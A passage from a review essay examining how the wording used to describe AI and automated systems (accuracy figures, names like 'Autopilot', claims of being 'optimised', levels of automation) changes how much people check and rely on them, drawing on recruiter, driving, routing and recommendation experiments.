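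Dell'Acqua's main theorem concerns actual improvements in the machine, which can lead to worse decisions. The recruiter checks everyone when the machine is useless and nobody when it is perfect, and makes no mistakes in either case. In between, some unchecked decisions go wrong. With the same p and C as before, raising the true precision from 1.5 to 2 raises the error rate from 1.4% to 4%, because the recruiter leaves 40% of cases unchecked instead of 10%.

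This recruiter knows the machine's precision exactly and is better off, since the saved effort is worth more to them than the extra errors. An employer who bears the cost of the errors but not of the effort may see it differently. An inflated description is worse because it leaves even the recruiter worse off, as they skip checks they would have made had they known the true precision.

The model assumes that checking always reveals the truth. Dell'Acqua's second theorem is that an understated claim can therefore waste a recruiter's time but never lead to a worse decision. He acknowledges that this assumption excludes cases in which the machine is more accurate than the person. His experiment shows that recruiters reading real résumés are often less accurate than the machine.

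### The experiment with recruiters

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters from an online freelance platform and gave each of them 44 applications for a software job. The recruiters had to decide whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. They did the first four applications alone and the next eight with their assigned AI tool, learning after each one whether they had been right. The main results come from the remaining 32 applications, for which they received no feedback.

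One group of recruiters had no AI. The others had a tool that was always right, a "good" tool that was right for about 85% of candidates, or a "bad" tool that was right for about 75%. Recruiters never saw the labels "good" and "bad". Users of the perfect tool read that it was almost always correct, in more than 99% of cases. Users of the other two tools read the accuracy figure and a short description of the tool's record. The 85% tool had been "performing very well", the firm was "very pleased" with the candidates it had selected, and it had made "a few mistakes" in close cases. The 75% tool had been "performing well", the firm was "pleased", and it had made "some mistakes".

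The table gives the results for the last 32 applications and excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. Each tool's figure is the average for recruiters without AI plus the tool's estimated effect.

| | No AI | 75% tool | 85% tool | Perfect tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
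| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

In the clearest result, recruiters with the 75% tool spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% tool, a highly significant difference. The number of clicks to open sections of the application barely differed (p = 0.29, or 0.49 after further adjustment). Recruiters with the 75% tool seem to have opened much the same information and thought about it for longer.

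The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Recruiters with the worse tool made slightly more correct decisions, but the difference of one percentage point could easily be due to chance (p of about 0.5). Dell'Acqua also combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence to score accuracy from 1 to 10. On this measure, recruiters with the worse tool scored about 0.2 points higher, with a p-value of 0.06 or 0.05, depending on the adjustments. The benefit of the 75% tool came mostly from recruiters with more hiring experience. These recruiters gained less than novices from the perfect tool because they overrode it more often.

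Recruiters with the 85% tool spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, while those with the 75% tool spent longer, so "falling asleep at the wheel" does not quite describe the times. The model does not predict the slowdown with the 75% tool, because in the model even a weak signal can only reduce checking. One possible explanation is that weighing a doubtful recommendation against one's own opinion is extra work. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with none. The results do not support that either, since recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better, though not significantly so.

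Collins raises the more basic problem that nobody can tell which part of the description mattered. The two versions differ in at least five places: how well the tool had performed, how pleased the firm was, how many mistakes there had been, whether the tool was right for a "vast" or a "large" majority, and the accuracy figure. Collins suspects that the figure had no effect, because people seldom react differently to 75% and 85%, but that some of the words may have. He suggests giving the better tool the more modest description. If this kept recruiters alert, there would be no reason to supply a worse tool.

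The tools themselves also differed, so the study can't separate the effect of the description, even taken as a whole, from the effect of the tool. Recruiters could have noticed odd recommendations, but they had little chance to learn the error rate from experience. Over the eight practice applications, the 85% tool would make 1.2 mistakes on average and the 75% tool would make 2. The description therefore plausibly accounts for much of the difference in time. The difference in correct decisions is harder to attribute to the description, because it also depends directly on how good the recommendations were.

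Collins expects the finding on time to hold up better in a replication than the one on accuracy. He points out that the better tool would have scored 85% if the recruiters had always followed it, while the recruiters using it scored 74%. In this task, more checking did not mean better results. A modest description is useful when operators can catch the system's errors, but recruiters who were right 72% of the time on their own were poorly placed to catch the errors of a tool that was right 85% of the time.

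### Telling people the accuracy, or wording it differently

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) compared people who used the same AI in a lie-detection task but had been told different things about it. The 545 participants read five transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American television show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person, and guessed which contestant in each was genuine. They then saw the AI's guesses and could keep their own answers or switch. They earned a $3 bonus if their final answer for a randomly chosen transcript was right.

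OpenAI's language model GPT-4 made the guesses, but the researchers selected transcripts so that the AI was right in one, two or three of the five. At each accuracy level, half of the participants learned how accurate the AI was before they chose, and the other half learned only that an AI had also guessed.

| AI's accuracy | Switched: accuracy hidden | Switched: accuracy disclosed | Final answers correct: hidden | Final answers correct: disclosed |
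|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | 26% | 25% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | 38% | 44% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | 48% | 46% |

When the AI's accuracy was hidden, people switched to it about equally often whatever its quality. Disclosing the accuracy significantly reduced switching to the two weaker AIs but made no significant difference for the best one. Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute this to people's expectations. Participants who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy thought on average that it had got about three of the five right, so a disclosed accuracy of 60% matched what they expected, while 20% and 40% were lower.

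Saying nothing about a system's accuracy still influences operators, because they make their own assumption, which in this experiment was generous. The experiment included no AI that was better than people expected, so we can't tell from it whether an impressive figure, the kind vendors more often give, makes people rely on a system more.

Disclosure did not eliminate over-reliance. An AI that is right 20% of the time does worse than a random choice among three contestants, yet informed participants still adopted its answer in 14% of transcripts. That share includes transcripts where they already agreed with the AI, so it understates how often they gave way when they disagreed. The benefit to accuracy is also less clear than the change in behaviour. With the worst AI, informed and uninformed participants both finished at about 25% accuracy. Bhattacharya and colleagues emphasise that the uninformed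 group ended five percentage points below its own first answers while the informed group did not decline, but this difference arises because the uninformed group happened to start higher. With the 40% AI, informed participants finished significantly ahead.

The accuracy figure gave these participants a new fact, and they were right to use it. *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, by Hunsicker, König and Langer, tested a change in wording that adds no information. The study asked 468 people to choose one of three systems for an organisation working in medicine, hiring, credit or criminal justice. The more accurate systems were harder to understand. Half of the participants read that the systems were accurate in 75%, 85% and 95% of cases, and the other half read that they had error rates of 25%, 15% and 5%.

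Hunsicker and colleagues expected the words "error rate" to push people towards the most accurate system, since mentioning errors makes people want to avoid them, but the wording did not affect which system people chose. They also expected people to think less of a system described by its errors, and the wording did affect how trustworthy participants rated their chosen system and how much they trusted it. So a buyer may choose the same product under either wording but think differently of it afterwards. Nobody in the study used a system, so it does not show whether the buyer's staff would then check its output differently.

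There is some evidence that the same wording affects acceptance. In an experiment by Kim and Song (2020), summarised by Hunsicker and colleagues, people solved a problem with an AI described as having either an 80% accuracy rate or a 20% error rate. People moved further towards the AI's suggestion when they had read the accuracy rate. They accepted even more when the description gave no figure, which fits the generous assumptions of the uninformed participants in the lie-detection study. Septiari and Goedono (2019) likewise found that people were more likely to accept recommendations from a decision aid that was "correct in 8 out of 10 cases" than from one that was "incorrect in 2 out of 10".

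Together, these studies suggest that mentioning a system's errors makes people accept less of its output. A person who has read "20% error rate" might check each suggestion carefully or might discount them all, and these studies do not show which. Dell'Acqua timed his recruiters but changed both the tool and its description. The experiments that kept the system fixed recorded choices, ratings or acceptance, but did not measure effort.

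### Driver assistance and the name "Autopilot"

Driving is one of the few activities in which researchers have watched people supervise a real system after reading different descriptions of it. Many new cars can control their speed and stay in their lane at the same time under certain conditions, which the Society of Automotive Engineers classes as Level 2 automation. The driver must still watch the road throughout and be ready to take over without notice. From Level 3 upwards, the car drives itself within set limits, and the person doesn't have to watch continuously.

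Safety researchers worry most about the name "Autopilot", which Tesla uses for a Level 2 system and which has also led to legal action. *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) summarises two surveys about the name. Nees (2018) found that consumers associated "Autopilot" with a higher level of automation than the names of other Level 2 systems. Teoh (2020) found that they were more likely to think various activities besides driving would be safe while using it. After a fatal crash in which overreliance on Autopilot was a factor, Christopher Hart of the US National Transportation Safety Board worried that the name might lead drivers to think they did not need to pay attention.

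Surveys like these are good evidence of what the name suggests to people who don't own the car. But some respondents will have heard of Tesla, so their answers may reflect news stories and the company's reputation as well as the name itself. Such surveys also can't show whether an owner who has used the system for a month still believes what the name suggested.

### AutonoDrive and DriveAssist

Singer and Jenness, working for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, put 90 drivers in the same car, a 2018 Cadillac with a Level 2 system called Super Cruise. They hid the maker's logos and gave the system a different invented name for each half of the drivers. Materials for "AutonoDrive" emphasised what the system could do and how much work it saved, while those for "DriveAssist" emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both versions contained the important safety information and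 no false statements.

The names were a small part of the difference. The AutonoDrive guide had a photograph of a smiling driver with her hands behind her head, while the DriveAssist driver kept her hands in her lap near the wheel. The narrator of the AutonoDrive video described the system's abilities energetically, then read out its limitations quickly in a flat voice. The experiment therefore tests a style of marketing and cannot show what the name contributed. The researchers also varied whether people learned from a printed guide, a video, or a researcher's demonstration on a motorway. Each driver then used the system for about 35 minutes on a 31-mile motorway route and answered questions before and after the drive.

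After the training, 88 of the 90 drivers correctly said that they could take their hands and feet off the controls but had to watch the road and be ready to act. The AutonoDrive group still expected far more of the system. In one set of questions, drivers judged whether the car would control its speed and stay in lane without help in 18 situations, such as a toll booth or faded lane markings. In another, they judged whether it would avoid eight possible collisions.

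| Outcome | Marketing: AutonoDrive compared with DriveAssist | Training: demonstration compared with guide and video |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs before the drive | More confidence in 7 of 18 control situations and all 8 collisions | Significant difference in 1 of 18 control situations and no collisions |
| Hands away from the wheel | 88% of the time, compared with 77% | No significant difference |
| Feet away from the pedals | 70% of the time, compared with 54% | 79% of the time, compared with 58% (guide) and 49% (video) |
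| Taking control within 4 seconds | No significant difference | Least likely after a demonstration |

Nearly everyone could state the rule that drivers must pay attention, so a test of that rule would have shown no difference between the groups. The descriptions changed which hazards drivers thought they had to watch for. A driver who believes the car will dodge a vehicle cutting in from the side has less reason to watch for one, even if they know the rule. In Dell'Acqua's terms, the AutonoDrive group believed the system had higher precision.

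Their behaviour differed accordingly, most of all at the beginning. In the first two-minute stretch analysed, soon after the system came on, the AutonoDrive group had their hands off the wheel 81% of the time and the DriveAssist group 61%. Over all four stretches combined, the gap was only 11 points, because the DriveAssist drivers relaxed as the drive went on. Every group used the system for 92–93% of the route, so the description did not affect whether people used it when a researcher had asked them to.

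The position of a driver's hands and feet shows how ready the driver is to act, but it is only an indirect measure of scrutiny. Super Cruise allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel, and a driver with folded arms may be watching the road closely. Singer and Jenness did not include where drivers looked among their main outcomes. The car's camera also triggered an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds, which would have limited any effect on attention.

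Near the end of the outward journey, the system handed control back without advance warning, signalling the handover with a beep and a flashing red light on the steering wheel. Among AutonoDrive drivers, 23% took more than five seconds to take the wheel, compared with 6% of DriveAssist drivers. But the difference between the two brands in how many drivers responded within four seconds was not significant (p = 0.22). Response time was also a poor measure because a researcher in the front passenger seat told slow drivers to take over, which cut the longest times short, and some drivers may have been waiting for the researcher, as the expert, to react.

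The demonstration affected behaviour differently from the marketing. People who had watched a researcher use the system kept their feet away from the pedals more and were slower to take back control, yet they held much the same beliefs about its abilities as people who had read the guide. Some of their confidence was reasonable, since they had already seen the system drive several miles without trouble, but the slower handoffs suggest they were overconfident.

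Of the AutonoDrive drivers, 42% said afterwards that the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist drivers. The AutonoDrive group still overestimated the system. Recognising a name as an exaggeration may not be enough to correct for it, perhaps because drivers cannot tell which of their expectations came from the exaggeration.

A German driving simulator experiment provides more direct evidence about attention. Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018), as summarised by Singer and Jenness, gave people introductory materials that either promoted or lowered trust in the same Level 3 system. People who had read the trust-promoting version spent more time looking at another task instead of the road and the instruments. They were less likely to intervene when it was unclear whether the automation was handling the situation, responded more slowly when it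 handed over control in an emergency, and crashed more often. Drivers check the automation by watching the road, so the experiment links the description of a system to how much people check it and to the consequences of checking less. People may look away more readily in a simulator because they know a crash won't hurt anyone.

### What experience corrects

Lee and See's account suggests that a description should matter less once operators have seen the system perform. The driving studies support this only in part. Beggiato and Krems (2013; also summarised by Singer and Jenness) gave 51 people one of three descriptions of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. One was accurate, one left out possible problems, and one added problems that did not exist. Everyone then made three trips in a simulator over six weeks.

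In a simulator experiment with 51 people, participants' beliefs about what the system could do began far apart and moved towards the truth. People who had read the overstated description began with high trust, lost some on each trip, and ended with the lowest trust of the three groups. Trust generally rose in the other two. A supplier who hides a system's problems may therefore gain some reliance in the first week and lose more later, though a simulator experiment of this size is a weak basis for predicting what customers will do.

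Singer and Jenness found almost the reverse after a single drive. Drivers in both groups became more confident, including about things the system could not do. The share of DriveAssist drivers who thought the car would slow down for a tight bend if its speed was set too high rose from 27% to 62%. The groups had differed on all eight possible collisions before the drive but differed significantly on only three afterwards, because the DriveAssist drivers had moved towards the AutonoDrive drivers' overconfidence. After the drive, 84% of DriveAssist drivers and 44% of AutonoDrive drivers still correctly answered that the system does not respond to vehicles at its sides.

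The contrast probably arose because these drivers rarely met a situation that tested their beliefs. They drove in dry weather and daylight on a quiet motorway, where the car performed well, and they seem to have taken this as evidence that it could also handle deer, sharp bends and cars cutting in. A later road study by Beggiato and colleagues (2015) is consistent with this. Fifteen people learned about the limits of adaptive cruise control and drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust settled after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours, and they tended to forget the limits they had not encountered. An accurate description can therefore lose its effect too, and it fades soonest for rare failures, where the description is the operator's only source of information.

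## Systems described as optimising an objective

The word "optimised" implies that the system has compared the alternatives and returned the best one, so an operator who wants to check the output has to ask by what measure it is best. Unlike an accuracy figure, the word doesn't indicate how often to expect a wrong answer.

Besides an objective function to maximise or minimise, optimisation software needs constraints, which determine which solutions are valid. Liu, Marriott and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing User Trust in Optimisation through Feedback and Interaction*, based their experiments on a company that sends electricians to customers. Each customer needs a visit of a certain length within a certain time window, and every electrician starts and ends the day at a depot. If F is the set of schedules that satisfy the constraints, and f(x) is the total distance of schedule x, the software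 looks for a schedule x* in F such that

f(x*) ≤ f(x) for every x in F

A vendor who calls a schedule optimal is claiming only that no schedule allowed by the system's constraints is shorter. The claim can mislead in three ways: length may be the wrong thing to measure, the constraints may allow schedules that nobody could carry out, or a shorter allowed schedule may exist.

### Checking the objective, the constraints and the solution

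Suppose one schedule covers 200 km but keeps one electrician out for eleven hours while another goes home at noon. A second schedule covers 212 km and gives everyone a normal day. Software that minimises distance returns the first. A dispatcher who knows that the software minimises distance, and has a view of what the company wants, can object to that schedule without using any mathematics.

Constraints are easier to get wrong, because somebody has to enter each one. If nobody has told the software that an electrician isn't certified for industrial sites, it will send that electrician to a factory whenever doing so saves distance. Leaving out a constraint can add schedules to F but can't remove any, so the minimum distance can only fall or stay the same. An incomplete set of constraints therefore tends to produce a schedule that looks better than the correct one. A surprisingly short total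 is a reason to look for a missing constraint, but a dispatcher could easily take it as a sign of clever software.

A dispatcher is less likely to notice an outdated constraint, because it won't make the schedule look impossible. For example, if a customer no longer needs a morning visit but the time window is still in the system, the schedule may be longer than necessary.

The hardest thing to judge by eye is whether the solution is close to the best one. The easier problems in Liu's first experiment had 8 customers and 3 electricians, which allows about 1.8 million ways of assigning and ordering the visits before the time windows rule any out. The harder ones had 15 customers and 4 electricians, which allows about a million billion. Software often stops before proving that no shorter solution exists. Liu and colleagues ran theirs for up to 30 minutes per problem and kept the best schedule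 it found.

So "optimised" may mean "the best we found before time ran out". Some programs also calculate a bound, a distance that no valid schedule can beat. If the bound is 190 km and the schedule covers 200 km, the schedule is at most 5.3% longer than the shortest possible. Without a bound, the dispatcher can still look for a better schedule. Liu and colleagues point out that when the objective is well defined, people who know the work can readily tell which of two schedules is better, even if they cannot tell whether either is the best.

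### How the word "optimal" can discourage checking

In Dell'Acqua's model, a recruiter who believes the machine is perfect does not check any applicants, and the word "optimal" invites a similar belief. The word can also draw attention away from the objective and the constraints, because a phrase like "the optimised route" sounds complete without stating them.

Experience doesn't correct the belief very well either. A recruiter may eventually learn whether a candidate was good, but a dispatcher whose vans return on time after 260 km learns that the schedule was feasible and never finds out that the software missed a 200 km one.

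The University of Surrey's press release *We trust AI with life and death decisions* draws a related distinction between prediction models, which estimate what will happen, and optimisation algorithms, which choose what should be done. It warns of "blind trust" in software that routes ambulances or loads delivery drones. The research it announces, by Wolfgang Garn, is a method for explaining solutions, and the release describes no test of how people respond to them. Garn demonstrates the method on the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. A machine learning model learns the structure of the solutions, and the method then explains in plain language which constraints mattered most and which trade-offs excluded other items. That could help an operator notice a wrong constraint, but it is less likely to reveal a missing one, because a constraint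 that nobody entered has no influence on the solution.

The argument that "optimal" discourages checking is still conjecture. Testing it would require showing everyone the same schedules, headed "optimised" for some people and "decided by the system" for others. Some schedules would have an unsuitable objective, some would break an unstated constraint, and some would be much longer than necessary. The experimenter would then count the faults of each kind that each group caught. Neither Liu and colleagues nor the other experimenters in this section made that comparison, and Langer's ten terms did not include "optimiser". Their studies examined what people do with an optimised output and with information about how the system produced it, rather than the effect of the word "optimised".

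### Watching a solver and trying to beat it

Liu and colleagues noted that there had been almost no research on users' trust in optimisation software, and ran two experiments. They first trained participants on the electricians' problem, so everyone knew the objective and the constraints, but not how close each schedule came to the best possible one.

In the first experiment, 28 people rated a good and a poor solver (a program that searches for a solution). The good solver's schedules were the best the researchers had found, and the poor solver's were 30% worse. One version of each solver showed only the finished schedule, while the other first played back the intermediate schedules next to a line chart of the falling distance. After four problems with each version, participants rated their trust in it from 1 to 7.

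The playback significantly raised trust in the poor solver but not in the good one, which people already rated highly. When neither solver had the playback, 5 of the 28 participants trusted the poor solver more than the good one. When both had it, 13 did, including 6 of the 14 participants who were familiar with optimisation or routing problems.

A falling line shows how much a solver has improved without showing how much improvement is still possible. If a solver starts at 400 km and finishes at 260 km, the chart looks impressive even if 200 km was possible. Participants said the drop convinced them that the solver was doing its job. Liu and colleagues had also adjusted the chart's scale so that the line fell about equally steeply for every solver, because people in a pilot had judged solvers by the slope. A common scale might have revealed the poor solver, so the amount of over-trust may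 be specific to this display.

The second experiment tested whether people are better at judging a solver when they can try to improve its schedules. Liu and colleagues added a medium solver, whose schedules were 15% worse than the best, and divided 30 people into three equal groups. One group could only look at the schedules. The second could drag a customer to another electrician or another place in the route and see the new distance. The third could also do this, and had a button that found the best order of visits for a single electrician.

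All three groups rated the poor solver lowest. However, five of the ten people who could only look trusted the medium solver more than the good one, while nobody with the button did. People with the button trusted the good solver more and the medium one less than those who could only look, as we would expect if their trust was better calibrated.

They did this without finding the best schedules. The best known schedules were about 13% shorter than the medium solver's and 23% shorter than the poor solver's, while the improvements people found with the button averaged 7.7% and 10.5%. Any improvement proves that a schedule was not optimal, but a failed attempt proves less, because small changes only produce schedules similar to the one on the screen. A schedule can be shorter than all of those and still be much longer than the best one.

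Better calibration also took more time for participants without a background in optimisation, though not for the experts. The non-experts spent significantly longer evaluating schedules when they could change them. This is some evidence of greater scrutiny, but the main results are trust ratings from groups of ten people who lost nothing by being wrong. Both experiments also changed what the software showed or let people do, not how anyone described it. For vendors, a button that lets users test the claim that a schedule is optimised is probably more useful than an animation illustrating that claim.

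### What "optimised" hides until someone names the objective

Trying to beat a schedule works when the operator and the software agree on what counts as better. They may not agree if the software also serves somebody else. Suppose that a provider ranks options by

score = (1 − w)U + wM

where U is the value to the user, M is the value to the provider, such as a commission, and w is the weight on the provider's interest, from 0 to 1. Option A has U = 10 and M = 0. Option B has U = 8 and M = 6.

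| Weight on the provider (w) | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 8.0 | A |
| 0.2 | 8.0 | 7.6 | A |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 7.5 | Tie |
| 0.3 | 7.0 | 7.4 | B |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 7.0 | B |

A's score is 10 − 10w and B's is 8 − 2w, so B ranks above A when w exceeds 0.25. The provider can truthfully call the ranking "optimised" at any weight. At w = 0.3, the user gets B, worth 8, when A, worth 10, was available. Searching for a higher-scoring option won't reveal this, because B has the highest score. Checking the constraints may not reveal it either, because they may be correct. The user has to know the objective to see the problem.

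A vague disclosure such as "We balance your interests with ours" hardly helps, because it is as true at w = 0.01 as at w = 0.9. Even the exact weight means little unless the user knows the units. If the provider measures M in units half as large, B's M becomes 12, and B overtakes A at a weight of about 0.14. Telling the user that another option was worth 2 points more to them would be more useful. A dispatcher whose routing software earns commission from a chain of fuel stations would learn more from "this route is 9 km longer than the shortest" than from a general statement about partners.

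### Whether users notice whose interests a ranking serves

Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tested whether people can tell from experience if an algorithm also serves the platform. The experiment used lotteries that paid $0, $5 or $10 in place of products. Each participant first answered a question about their attitude to risk, which Schleef used to estimate how much they would value any lottery. One algorithm ranked lotteries by that value alone (w = 0). The other put the participant's value and the money a platform would save by paying out less on a common scale, then weighted them equally (w = 0.5).

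The 284 people in the final sample chose from ten lotteries at a time, in ten rounds with each algorithm. They knew the rankings only as "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2" and had no information about what either was designed to optimise. They chose the top-ranked lottery 44.6% of the time with the user-serving ranking and 21.3% of the time with the platform's ranking, where their choices were on average about two places further down the list. They spent about 18 seconds per choice with either ranking.

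People responded to a worse ranking, but not enough to protect themselves. With the platform's ranking, they chose lotteries with an expected payout $0.70 lower per round. Allowing for each person's attitude to risk, the loss was equivalent to $0.57.

Schleef then gave each participant a dollar to spend on influencing which algorithm they would get for ten more rounds. Each algorithm started with a 50% chance, and raising that chance by one percentage point cost two cents. Participants paid an average of $0.14 towards the user-serving algorithm, enough to raise its chance from 50% to 57%. Their actual gains, the time they saved, the order of the algorithms and their attitude to risk together explained only about 3% of the variation in payments.

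The payments are hard to interpret as a test of whether participants recognised what the platform's ranking was doing, because paying nothing would have maximised their earnings. Only one round would count towards the bonus, and the difference between the algorithms was too small to justify the price. Even someone who understood the ranking exactly could sensibly keep the dollar. The weak relation between payments and gains is better evidence that participants had only a rough idea of which ranking suited them. Schleef concludes that a choice between algorithms may not be enough to protect consumers, and leaves to future studies whether telling them the objectives would make it enough.

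### What people want a system to optimise for

Even a provider that earns no commission has to choose an objective. Dove, Balestra and colleagues (2020), in *Good for the Many or Best for the Few?*, asked people to choose between two kinds of advice. In one scenario, a driver has to catch a flight. The first route gives a 90% chance of catching it, but only 15% of drivers will follow it because it looks like a detour. The second gives only a 15% chance, but 90% will follow it because it looks direct. Other participants considered an investment plan, training for a race or a healthier lifestyle. Half of all participants saw a milder contrast, with 60% and 45% in place of 90% and 15%.

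Of the 817 people in the analysis, 80.5% wanted the app to show the advice that was more likely to work for someone who followed it. The share was 90% for the flight and about 74% for race training and for lifestyle. It made no significant difference whether participants answered as the app's developer, as its user, or as someone judging which advice was more ethical.

Dove and colleagues present this as a choice between the individual and the many, but in their examples both kinds of advice help about as many people. Of 1,000 drivers, 150 would follow the detour and 135 of them would catch their flight, while 900 would follow the direct route and 135 of them would catch theirs. Participants also read that anyone who followed neither kind of advice had a 1% chance of success, which puts the detour slightly ahead overall. The milder contrast also gives almost equal totals. The more popular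 advice could therefore help more people only if partial success counted, as it might with diet or savings. Dove and colleagues note that it can't count for a flight, and the preference was strongest in that case.

The study also excluded almost half of the 1,589 people it recruited, many of them for failing a question about how the two probabilities were related. The remaining answers, which are about hypothetical screens, suggest that people who see "the best route" will usually assume it means best for whoever follows it. If an app instead chose routes by how many drivers were likely to accept them, users could not tell that from the word "best".

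### Showing the trade-offs

When no single objective is clearly right, the provider could show people the alternatives. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping Designers in the Loop*, did this with software that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. They generated a family of models that differed in how they traded off total errors against disparity, the gap between Black and white defendants in the number of wrong predictions of a given kind. The models ranged from one that made 1,253 errors with a disparity of 158 to one that made 1,651 errors with a disparity of 21. Every model was *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no alternative could improve on one measure without getting worse on the other, so a vendor could truthfully call any of them optimal.

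Yu, Yuan and colleagues recruited 301 online workers, included 286 of them in the analysis, and interviewed six experts on criminal justice. They tested no designers, despite the paper's title. Some workers explored the models through a diagram and others through a text display, with controls for changing the balance. A comparison group answered the questions without first exploring the models.

On the questions about trade-offs, the comparison group got 37% right, the diagram group 56% and the text group 66%. Yet all three groups gave their own understanding similarly high ratings. This matters for any plan that relies on users to ask about the objective, because people who don't realise they have missed a trade-off have no reason to ask.

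When the workers who used the displays chose a model, 22% picked the one with the least disparity, 17% picked the one with the fewest errors, and the rest chose something in between. Trust rose for 22.3% of these workers and fell for 25.1%, so an average alone could have suggested that the display had no effect. One participant who lost trust remarked that researchers could apparently adjust the parameters to get almost any result they wanted, which is a reasonable conclusion to draw about an "optimal" model. However, just answering the questions changed trust for 30% of the comparison group, so the display accounts for only part of the change. Nobody had to accept or reject a prediction, so the effect on reliance is unknown.

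### Side effects of telling people what a system attends to

What people are told about a system can also change how they behave towards it. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and told participants different things about how it learned their taste. Everyone first used the player for five minutes with no information about the algorithm. Before the next session, one group read that the algorithm would give more weight to their "likes" and "dislikes", another read that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song, and a third was told nothing. The player actually drew songs at random from the same pool for everyone, so the groups differed only in what they were told.

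Among the 657 people in the analysis, those who had read about likes and dislikes rated an average of 11.7 songs in the second session, compared with 6.4 for those who had read about listening time. The uninformed group rated about three fewer songs than the first group and about three more than the second. Few experiments isolate the effect of a description this well and also measure behaviour.

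Cen and colleagues interpret the difference as strategy, meaning that users shaped their behaviour to get better songs later. They argue that participants were not just trying to please the researchers. This is supported by the people who had read only about listening time, who rated less even though nobody had told them to. However, if people adapted only for their own benefit, the description should have had a larger effect on the half of participants who expected personal recommendations at the end. Those participants rated more songs and skipped more than the other half, but the effect of the description on them was not clearly larger. Cen and colleagues suggest that some people strategise out of habit, and nearly half of the participants said they strategise on the platforms they normally use.

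Participants in this experiment were told what data the system learns from rather than what its objective is, and their song ratings were a form of feedback rather than scrutiny. Still, the result suggests that logs may not measure reliance accurately. A dispatcher who hears that routing software learns from overrides may override acceptable schedules to teach it a preference, or accept a poor schedule on an unusual day to avoid teaching it the wrong lesson. The overrides would then no longer show which schedules the dispatcher thought were wrong.

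Displaying a quantity can also affect the operator's priorities. Green and Chen (2021) found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* that showing people a risk score made them weigh risk more heavily in their decisions, which is different from improving their estimate of the risk. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial must weigh the risk against the defendant's liberty, job and family, but the score measures only the risk.

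This complicates the case for naming the objective. A dispatcher needs to know that the software minimises distance to be able to question it. But if the screen shows total kilometres in large type and omits driver fatigue, the dispatcher may gradually come to believe that distance is what matters. If Green and Chen's finding carries over to scheduling, a vendor should display what the objective leaves out, such as the longest shift, next to the distance.

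In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, Köbis and colleagues (2025) found that people became more dishonest when they delegated a task to a machine by setting it a goal. One plausible reason is that a goal such as "maximise profit" lets someone benefit from cheating without having to ask for it, whereas someone who writes "report a higher number than the true one" can hardly avoid noticing that the instruction is dishonest. Setting a goal changes how a person controls the machine as well as how they describe its task, so the finding does not isolate the effect of wording. Supervisors still have a reason to check which methods a goal permits, because the person who chose it may have preferred not to look. Whether others see the system as a tool or a colleague may also affect whom they blame afterwards.

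## Systems described as informing, recommending or deciding

Operators need to know how much of the job a system leaves to them, as well as what its objective is. Routing software could list tomorrow's road closures, propose a schedule, or send the schedule to drivers unless the dispatcher cancels it. Vendors loosely label such products "insights", "recommendations" or "automated decisions". Human factors researchers classify automation more precisely, and they have tested what happens at different levels of their scheme when the automation is wrong.

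### Stages and levels of automation

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that a machine can take over into four stages. These are acquiring information, as a radar does; analysing it to infer, for example, where an aircraft will be in two minutes; selecting a course of action; and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, so a system may do all the analysis but leave the choice to the operator.

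For the choice itself, they used a ten-level scale that goes back to work by Sheridan and Verplank in the 1970s:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
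| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

Levels 2 to 4 differ in how far the computer narrows the choice, while levels 5 and above differ in who starts the action and who hears about it. Engineers call level 5 management by consent and level 6 management by exception.

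The other stages have levels of automation too. A simple aid to acquiring information might steer a sensor, a more automated one highlights some of the incoming data, and a still more automated one hides the rest. So a system that "only informs" can leave its operator with very little other data to check it against.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that a single scale implies that people lose some control whenever automation increases. Liu's routing tool is a counterexample, and it has no obvious place among the ten levels. The software found the best order of visits at the press of a button, while the person decided which visits to move.

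### One warning in three forms

Suppose ice has formed on the tail of a small airliner during approach. The tailplane normally pushes the rear of the aircraft down, so if ice makes it stall, the nose drops. Pilots recover by pulling back and raising the flaps. If ice makes the wing stall instead, they do nearly the opposite, lowering the nose and adding power. A pilot who mistakes one stall for the other can make things worse.

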